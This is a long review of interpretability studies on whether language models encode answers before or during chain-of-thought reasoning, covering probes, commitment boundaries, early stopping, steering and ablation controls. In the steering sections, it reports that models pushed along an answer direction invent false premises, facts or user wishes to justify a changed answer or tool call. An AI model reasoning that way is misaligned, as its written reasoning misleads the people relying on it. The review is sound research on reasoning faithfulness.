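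This result is compatible with the success of many other linear probes, because those usually read a fixed position. Cox and colleagues read the colon before the reasoning, Wong and colleagues read line breaks and the answer prefix, and Kudo and colleagues fitted a new probe for every position in their template. A linear probe for arbitrary tokens has a harder task, because the same weights have to work in the middle of a word, after a comma and at the end of an argument.

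The single-token probe probably fails partly because most tokens don't need to hold the answer. The hidden state at a token has to help predict the next one, and in the middle of a routine phrase the answer may be irrelevant. If the model needs the answer later, attention can retrieve it from an earlier token. Suppose 5% of tokens held a perfectly readable answer and the others held nothing. With chance at 28%, a single-token probe would be right 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 31.6% of the time, close to the measured value. An attention probe could be right at every point after the first of these tokens. Many other arrangements would also give about 32%, so the calculation shows only that a poor average is compatible with a strong signal at a few tokens.

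The direction may also change with the position. If "yes" raised some entry of the hidden state at the end of a sentence but lowered it after a comma, a separate linear probe for each position could succeed, but the two effects would cancel in a shared probe.

The linear probe may have failed partly because of its training settings. Boppana and colleagues tuned the settings for the attention probe, then used them for both kinds of probe. The attention probe itself fell to about 25.5% when they made the learning rate a hundred times smaller. Tuning the linear probe separately might have improved it, though probably not enough to close the 56-point gap.

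Linear readouts can still work at arbitrary tokens in short, regular texts, such as the arithmetic templates of Zhang and colleagues. But a direction that works at the colon shows only how the model represents the answer there, so the same dot product may not track the answer through the next thousand tokens.

### Answers that appear near the end

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, also read one hidden state at a time, but with a more flexible tool. Their reader, Tele-Lens, compresses the state h to 256 numbers, applies a non-linear function, expands the result and passes it to the model's own unembedding matrix U:

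answer probabilities = softmax(U · B · GeLU(A · h))

Training adjusts the matrices A and B, while U stays fixed. GeLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The researchers trained a reader for each layer on 12 tasks together, using about 2.4 million hidden states from Qwen3-32B. They did the same for a 7B model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The best layers were between the middle and the end of the model, and the researchers used layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B for most of their analysis.

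One task was to say whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models solved it by counting through the digits in writing. Between the second-to-last digit and the last, the probability that the probe gave to the eventual answer rose from 0.51 to 0.97 for the 7B model and from 0.51 to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. Another task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. The answer again became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

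The late rise makes sense for counting, since every further occurrence of the digit reverses the answer. To know the answer earlier, the model would have to count the remaining occurrences internally. Qwen3-32B apparently could not do this, since it got only 46.8% of these questions right without reasoning, about the level of guessing. The arithmetic results of Kudo and colleagues fit the same explanation, because the answer became readable when all but one of the calculations had been written out.

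On MMLU and commonsense questions, by contrast, Tele-Lens detected a signal within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues describe this as a vague sense of the answer rather than a plan. They note that on almost every task, the early readout was correct less often than the model was when it answered without reasoning. That comparison does not settle how precise the model's information was, because Tele-Lens, like Dalton's probes, reads a single state, while the model can keep calculating.

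### A sudden rise in confidence

When a model is made to answer before it has finished reasoning, its answer stops changing partway through many texts. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this point in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence p in it. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase in p over the sentence before. If p after each of six sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.95, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

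In 3,119 texts by gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Every text has a largest increase by definition, so it is this difference in size that shows a sudden change. After the largest increase, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full reasoning. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's reasoning and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's.

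Before the boundary, many texts contained a "mid-guess", a fairly confident answer that the model later dropped. On a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 688 tokens when it contained a mid-guess and 306 when it did not.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard mathematics problems by up to 5. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other they kept the whole text and changed only the numbers after it. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same:

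| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because, when the text after the boundary was changed, the model still had access to the intact first part, which often contains the result. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The text after the boundary rarely changes the answer when the model writes it normally, but errors in it can change an answer that seemed settled.

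Hedging words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. This seems to conflict with the lower rate of turning points that Boppana and colleagues found in high-confidence texts. But the first study counted opening words, while Boppana and colleagues asked a language model to find real changes of course, so the two may have measured different things. Either way, a reader cannot tell from these words alone whether the answer is still open.

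### Why the timing differs between studies

Taken at face value, the studies place the emerging answer at the start, in the middle and at the end of the reasoning. Much of the difference comes from what they asked and how they read it:

| Study | Reader | Target | When the target becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudo and colleagues | One linear probe per position and layer | Value of each variable | One-step values before the reasoning, others during it |
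| Boppana and colleagues | Attention over all tokens so far | Eventual answer | At once on MMLU, gradually on GPQA-Diamond |
| Xu and colleagues | Non-linear reader of one token | Eventual answer | Early signal on knowledge questions, near the end in counting |
| Scalena and colleagues | Forced answering, then attention over recent sentences | Whether the current answer is final | On average near the middle, depending on the model |

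Difficulty explains the contrast between MMLU and counting. Boppana and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found an early signal on MMLU, using different models and readers. A model can often recall the answer to an exam question in one pass, but it cannot count a long sequence that way. Two readers can also give different results on the same text. A late signal from a single-token reader may mean that the answer did not exist earlier, or that it was encoded at tokens the reader did not use. For counting, the model's failure to answer correctly without written reasoning supports the first explanation.

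Scalena and colleagues argue that the model family matters more than difficulty, but they had already removed the easiest texts, those where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence in the answer by less than 0.5. Many of the MMLU texts that Boppana and colleagues call performative would not have passed this filter. The filter leaves less variation in difficulty, which makes differences between models stand out. The two findings are compatible. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS also have widely different slope gaps on the same GPQA-Diamond questions.

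An early readout could also reflect the option the model is about to mention. Han and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B's MMLU reasoning with an attention reader, which predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option mentioned. This makes the explanation less likely for MMLU.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If a probe can detect when the answer has settled, the model could stop there instead of generating the rest of its reasoning. This requires the probe to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. Boppana and colleagues found that their probes for DeepSeek-R1 were close to calibrated on both question sets, although the probes were trained only on MMLU. The GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

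Their rule stops the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence in one option reaches a threshold, and takes that option as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% and also kept 97%.

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the stage of the reasoning instead of the answer. For each sentence, it predicts whether the model has no confident answer, a temporary one or its final one. It reads the hidden state at the end of the sentence, together with an attention-weighted average over a window of recent ones:

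c(i) = Σ α(j) V h(j), summed over the recent sentences j

stage = softmax(W · ReLU([c(i), L h(i)]))

V, L and W are learned matrices, the states h are normalised beforehand, and the square brackets join two vectors into one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so this probe is not linear, although the paper describes the stages as linearly decodable.

The probe's target is closer to a decision than the answer is, since a temporary guess and a final one can be equally confident and differ only in whether the model later changes its answer. On the mathematics problems used for training, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the boundary within two sentences in 92% of texts and too early in 6%. On other datasets, the probe for Qwen3-14B detected the boundary too early in up to 21% of texts.

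The researchers stopped gpt-oss-20b after the probe made one or more consecutive "final" predictions, then forced an answer. On new problems from the same mathematics set, stopping after one prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Stopping after five saved 26% and kept 98%. Cutting every text at the same percentage of its length lost more accuracy for the same saving, so the probe responds to the individual text. On logic puzzles, stopping with the probe saved only 6% of the tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

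Xu and colleagues skipped the reasoning when Tele-Lens made a confident prediction within the first five tokens. At their strictest threshold, this rule skipped Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the counting problems. Average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

These savings are useful, but accuracy is only a rough test of whether the answer had settled. Stopping early can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so overall accuracy may barely change. For GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, the probe's early answers were correct more often than the model's final answers, so the two must have differed on at least some questions.

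## Interventions: changing the hidden state along the direction

A probe can predict the answer well enough to stop the reasoning early even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Interventions test whether the model uses it by changing the hidden state along the direction while the model runs.

### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at one layer:

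h_steered = h + α w

A positive strength α pushes the state towards "yes", and a negative α pushes it towards "no". If w is the mean difference, α = 1 moves a state by the full distance from the average "no" to the average "yes". Patching, which the multiple-choice studies used, copies a value that the model produced in another run, whereas steering can create values that the model never produces.

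The opposite intervention removes the direction. With w scaled to length 1,

h_removed = h − (w · h) w

For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 2), the score w · h is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2w from h gives the new state (−0.32, 0.24), which has a score of 0. Doing this for every question gives them all the same score, so later layers can no longer use the score to tell questions apart. But if scores usually lie between 5 and 7, a score of 0 is outside the usual range and can disrupt the model.

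Any large enough change to a hidden state can alter the answer, so both interventions need a baseline. The usual baseline for steering is to add a random vector orthogonal to w with the same length as the steering vector, and for removal it is to remove the same number of random directions. These baselines are fairly easy to beat, because hidden states vary mostly along relatively few directions and a random vector hardly overlaps with them. A harder test uses a direction that separates two groups of examples that differ in something unrelated to the answer.

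If steering has no effect, the steering method may have failed. Han and colleagues therefore first steered at the position where the model gives its answer, where an effect should be easiest to get. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from their steering experiment.

### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). BERT is a Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. One round is rarely enough, because a probe finds a direction that works for reading the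 property, and removing that direction can leave much of the signal in place.

They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word from its last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
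|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read the start and end of phrases far better than the baseline, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

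Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether the procedure also removed information that is merely correlated with the property. They gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations. There it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had evidently removed more than the relations themselves.

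A property that has no effect at one layer may still matter elsewhere. For example, BERT could have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing them also had a small effect when the word was hidden from BERT, lowering accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

A probe's direction can also combine parts the model uses with parts it ignores. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the model relied on most. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features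 that only the probe used and 1% for random features.

Removing a single answer direction can also have a large effect. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the answer token's direction at four depths changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, and in up to 55% for a 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on logic problems. These figures mean little without a comparison with random directions, because the removal may damage the model's processing in general as well as remove the answer.

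### An answer direction before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues combined several of these tests to study answers that a model may have settled on before it reasons. They used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Besides the sports questions, the models answered three other kinds of yes-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a statement follows from a description (for example, of the order of three books on a shelf), and whether an action is socially acceptable.

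As described earlier, they fitted a mean-difference direction to the hidden states at the colon before the reasoning. They also took 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task and interfered with the written reasoning. In one version they replaced it with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 edited the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives average accuracy over the five models and the range across models for the other measures:

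| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | AUC at the colon | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4%, 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 68.6%, 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social judgement | 85.8%, 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 72.2%, 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

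The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but for none of the five that involved logical deduction. Cox and colleagues explain this exception by saying that reasoning is useful on that task, and if a model works out the answer while writing, there is little to read beforehand.

This explanation fits the tasks where reasoning hardly helps, but fits the other two less well. Reasoning raised accuracy on the sports questions by 9 percentage points, almost as much as on logical deduction, yet the probes did much better on the sports questions. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, and also had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC. Its accuracy was only 62%, so it may often have been close to guessing, which would limit any probe.

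Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Cox and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the answer usually does not depend on the reasoning. However, the model can still work out the answer from the question when it reaches the answer, so this result does not show that the answer already existed at the colon. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, kept all 50 of its answers on logical deduction, although the AUC at the colon was only 0.69.

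Wrong reasoning had a much stronger effect, especially on anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect. An answer that a probe can read with near certainty before the reasoning can therefore still change if the reasoning supports the other answer. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly".

### Steering towards the other answer

For the steering test, Cox and colleagues used the layer with the highest AUC and added the direction to its hidden state at every token after the prompt. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, pushed each towards the wrong answer, and raised the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. As a baseline, they drew a new random vector for each question, orthogonal to the fitted direction and equal to it in length.

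The fitted direction changed more answers than the random vectors for every model and task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report a flip rate of over 50% in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, the study's workshop abstract. This number is not very informative on its own, because the random vectors' flip rate also approached 50% at high strengths. If steering disrupts a model so much that it picks between two answers at random, its answer will change half the time.

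The gap between the two curves is more useful than the height of either. It was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors disturbed these larger models less. High strengths also produced many outputs without a recognisable answer. The flip rate excludes these, so at high strengths it describes only the remaining outputs.

The direction worked towards both "yes" and "no", depending on the sign of α, which makes the result more convincing. So does the random assignment of letters to "yes" and "no", because it means the vector cannot have worked simply by raising the logit of one letter.

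On a sports question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model without steering stated a true premise and correctly answered "no". With steering towards "yes" at strength 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed. For example, given that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, Gemma 2 2B repeated this fact and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

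Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the reasoning behind such wrong answers by two criteria: whether it contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. They then drew a random sample of 200 of these cases to check how consistent the labels were:

| Reasoning after steering | Cases in the first round |
|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion follows | 47 |
| True premises, conclusion does not follow | 40 |
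| False premise, conclusion does not follow | 108 |
| No fault found | 5 |

In a second round, GPT-5-mini assigned the same label in 81.5% of cases.

They use these patterns to argue against two other explanations of the steering effect. The first is that steering simply breaks the model's ability to reason, but they argue that invented premises like the one about Messi fit the new answer too well to come from a broken model. The second is that steering changes the content of the reasoning, which then determines the answer, but in some cases the reasoning stayed true and only the conclusion changed.

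The counts weaken the first argument. More than half of the sampled cases had both faults, and this share tended to grow with the intervention's strength, as we would expect if the intervention were damaging the model generally. GPT-5-mini also did not classify the answers that random vectors had flipped. If those answers contained invented premises just as often, the premises would be weak evidence about the fitted direction.

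To see what the direction represents, Cox and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. Many of the top tokens were word fragments with no clear meaning, but some fitted the task, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social judgements. They conclude that the direction represents general concepts like implausibility rather than a stored answer such as "A". Steering may then change how the model judges the sentence. If it makes the model treat "Messi took a free throw" as plausible, calling Messi a basketball player is consistent with that judgement.

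### Steering a tool call

Esakkiraja and colleagues ran a similar study on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call one of the tools listed in the prompt. The questions came from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. In some, a tool fits the user's request, while in others no tool fits, the request lacks necessary details, or the model can answer directly.

Just before the first token of reasoning, the best logistic probe had an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Predictions got worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered and were almost perfect at the end. The early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases.

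Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to uncertainty that the model introduces as it begins to think. But single-token linear probes tend to fail at arbitrary points in the text, and the 5% mark is an arbitrary point, unlike the start and end of the reasoning. Probe failure could also explain the dip, so the dip alone is not evidence that the model reconsidered.

The early signal may also reflect whether a listed tool fits the request, rather than a decision the model has made. The BFCL questions combine one set in which no tool fits with another in which a tool clearly does. A probe that detected this difference would predict most of the model's choices, even if the model had not yet chosen.

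For steering, they switched from the logistic probe to the mean difference between states that led to a tool call and states that did not, both taken just before the reasoning. They added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, and tested 100 new questions in each direction. The table gives the share of choices that changed when the models reasoned before acting:

| Model and benchmark | Strengths | From tool call to none | From none to tool call |
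|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The strengths in the last row are higher because the hidden states were much larger in that setting. Most rates rise steadily with strength, but GLM-Z1-9B kept nearly nine in ten of its tool calls on When2Call at every strength tested.

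As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction that separates true from false statements in logic puzzles. This changed no choices for either model on either benchmark. It is a better control than a random vector because such a direction is useful to the model in other contexts, but it is only distantly related to the decision being studied. A direction for "the request is incomplete" or "a listed tool fits" would test more directly whether the vector represents the decision itself or one of the reasons for it.

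In one example, the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it could not play songs. With steering at strength 12, its reasoning covered the same considerations but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a suitable search tool. When steered away from calling the tool, the model generated almost three times as much text, including doubts about whether the city needed a state, and requested more information.

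The language models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the reasoning with and without steering. On When2Call, they agreed on the label for 58 of the tool calls that steering added for Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. When steering removed a tool call, such inventions were rare, and the reasoning more often became hesitant or changed course.

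Steering could change the reasoning a lot without changing the choice. When Qwen3-4B kept its tool call on When2Call despite steering, its reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens on average. For instance, in response to a question about the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model generated a long discussion of whether the tool accepted states, then made the same call as before.

### Does the effect pass through an early decision?

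Both directions are taken from hidden states before the reasoning starts, but both studies also steered every later token. The added vector could therefore change the early state, the content of the reasoning, or the choice at the moment the model gives its answer. The experiments do not show that steering changes a decision the model has already made before it reasons.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may come from steering at the answer tokens. Their cases of true premises with a false conclusion fit this possibility well, since steering at the end could change the answer without changing the reasoning. They suggest stopping the steering before the final sentence. Steering only at the colon would test for an early decision even more directly.

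The results for Qwen3-4B hint that steering works largely through the text the model writes. Esakkiraja and colleagues also ran this model without reasoning, and steering at strength 12 then had less effect in every comparison. On When2Call, it removed 18% of tool calls instead of 49% and added calls in 29% of cases instead of 62%. Reasoning gives the vector more tokens to act on, which could explain the difference. There would be no obvious reason for it if steering mainly overwrote a finished decision. The patching experiments on arithmetic also suggest that the text matters, since the changed states affected the answer only through what the model went on to write.

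The strengths are another reason for caution. According to the formulas in both papers, a strength of 8 or 12 adds eight or twelve times the average difference between the two groups to the hidden state at every token. This can push the state far outside the range the model normally produces. The flips show that the model can respond to the direction, but they don't measure how much its ordinary answers depend on the much smaller differences that normally occur along it.

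A direction can also predict the answer well and still have almost no effect when added to the hidden state. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was weaker on this model for most tasks, but its AUC on anachronisms was above 0.9. Steering changed a negligible share of answers compared with random vectors, even on anachronisms. Steering had similarly little effect in the arithmetic study of yes-no log-odds described earlier.

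Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend less on an early answer and more on their written reasoning because reinforcement learning has trained them to use that reasoning. But the two reasoning models in the tool-call study could be steered, so this can't be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS 20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they expected this design to need a different technique. Steering may therefore have failed either because of how the model uses the answer or because of how the researchers tried to change it.

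*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites both studies and treats it as established that models encode answers before they generate text. That is a fair summary of the probe results for many yes-no tasks, but the evidence that models rely on this early encoding is considerably weaker.

### Pathways that the model does not normally use

An intervention can change the answer through a pathway that the model does not use when it runs normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number does not affect the output, and the second would but is always zero, so only the third carries the input through the network.

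An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we copy the component along (1, 1, 0) from the second state into the first. The two states differ along this direction because of their first numbers, but the patch spreads the difference equally over the first two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1, even though the output alone makes the direction (1, 1, 0) seem to hold the input.

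Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In each test sentence, two people, such as Mary and John, went somewhere together, and one then gave something to the other. When John was the giver, GPT-2 had to supply the last word, "Mary". To do so, it stores which name came first. The researchers searched for a direction in the hidden layer of an MLP and in the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired.

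The MLP maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. For the residual stream, the researchers counted a dimension as disconnected if the three attention heads that mainly determine the name take no input from it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

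| What the patch copies | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of its effect. Copying the entire layer even made the right name slightly more likely. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. All updates to a token position pass through the residual stream, so no earlier signal can bypass a patch there. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in such bottlenecks. In the MLP, they found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which strongly suggests that such directions exist even when the layer has learned nothing about the task.

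Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that hidden states naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include some of these dimensions. In the tiny network, they apply the test to the third number itself, which both sides consider the right place. When they remove the disconnected part of this direction, the rest keeps only 20% of the effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

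That figure depends on whether the remaining part of the direction, the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), is scaled back to length 1. If it is, it restores the full output of 5. The remainder of the misleading direction, scaled the same way, does too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test does not expose the misleading direction here with or without the scaling, so the example supports the view that this test alone is not enough.

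Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in the score difference can indeed reflect a small effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the score difference halves, but the model still picks the same name. This matters less for the average sentence in the GPT-2 test, where the odds started at about 33 to 1. The two sides of the dispute came to share an author, Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

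In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a simpler check that compares the effect of a direction with the effect of copying the whole state. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In one test, they copied the last hidden state between two movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A learned direction moved the log-odds of "terrible" against "great" three times as far as the whole state did, so the rest of the state must then have moved the log-odds the other way by about twice the effect of the whole.

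Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to a training goal that always rewards a larger effect, which selects directions that exaggerate it. When they instead rewarded the direction for matching the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. The GPT-2 direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so the size of its effect may be somewhat inflated even if its location is right.

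These problems apply less to the mean differences used for steering answers and tool calls. Nobody trains a mean difference to have a large effect, and it has no component along dimensions where the two groups do not differ on average. In the tiny network, the difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), which is zero for the unused second number. Both steering studies also work in the residual stream.

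But the researchers choose the strength freely, and neither study compares the result with a natural change of state. One could make this comparison by copying the whole hidden state at the colon from a question the model answers "yes" into one it answers "no", then letting it reason without further interference. The share of answers that change would indicate how much the answer depends on that state. Copying only the component along the answer direction would then show how much of this effect the direction accounts for.

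## Control experiments: does the probe read the answer?

A probe that predicts the eventual answer on new questions may be reading something other than an answer the model has formed. The table lists the main alternative explanations for the probe's success and a control for each. The last row covers the opposite mistake of concluding that the information is missing because a probe failed to find it.

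| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe has learned the labels itself | Train it on random labels and compare |
| The wording of the question gives the label away | Train a classifier on the text alone, and compare only similar questions |
| One layer scored best by luck | Choose the layer on separate data |
| The model is about to write the candidate's name | Train a second probe to predict the next name |
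| A failed probe was too insensitive | Plant a known signal in the hidden states and try to recover it |

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task.

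| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so it used almost all of its extra capacity to memorise.

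Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer gave 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than the first, but had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to read there. Even with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, a probe reached 96.3% accuracy. A peak in a plot of accuracy by layer may therefore show where the probe can best learn the label from other information, such as the word's identity, rather than where the model has worked out the label.

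The control task also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it is unlike natural language because a word like "love" always has the same tag in the control task, but can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective, but another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite.

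For answer probes, memorising matters less if each question supplies only one hidden state, because a memorised label doesn't help on a new question. It is a greater risk when many states come from the same text, because the probe can match a test state to a text from training and output that text's label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probe every token of a chain of thought, so they keep all states from one question on the same side of the split. Random labels test only for memorising, so a probe that adds two numbers found in the hidden state would fail on them even though it computes part of the answer itself.

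### What the text already gives away

A probe may also succeed because the prompt makes the label easy to guess. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested this on a task where Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. The baseline was a logistic regression on the words of the prompt, with no access to the model.

They also had to deal with a flaw in the data. The examples that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the silent ones came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could do well by telling the two sources apart. Mendi and Bent therefore compared examples only within the same type of scenario. They chose the layer on separate data and obtained these AUCs:

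| Source of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.631 |
| Hidden state before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Hidden state after the reasoning | 0.976 |

The difference between the first two rows is smaller than the text baseline's reported uncertainty of 0.053. The probe could have detected a decision at the end of the prompt if there had been one, because when the same model was fine-tuned to decide immediately, without reasoning, the probe's AUC there was 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline.

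Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68. Mendi and Bent infer that the decision forms late. That is plausible, but single-token linear probes often fail at arbitrary points in a text, and a probe at the end may only detect a conclusion the model has already written. On full conversations, rather than the shortened ones used here, they found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline.

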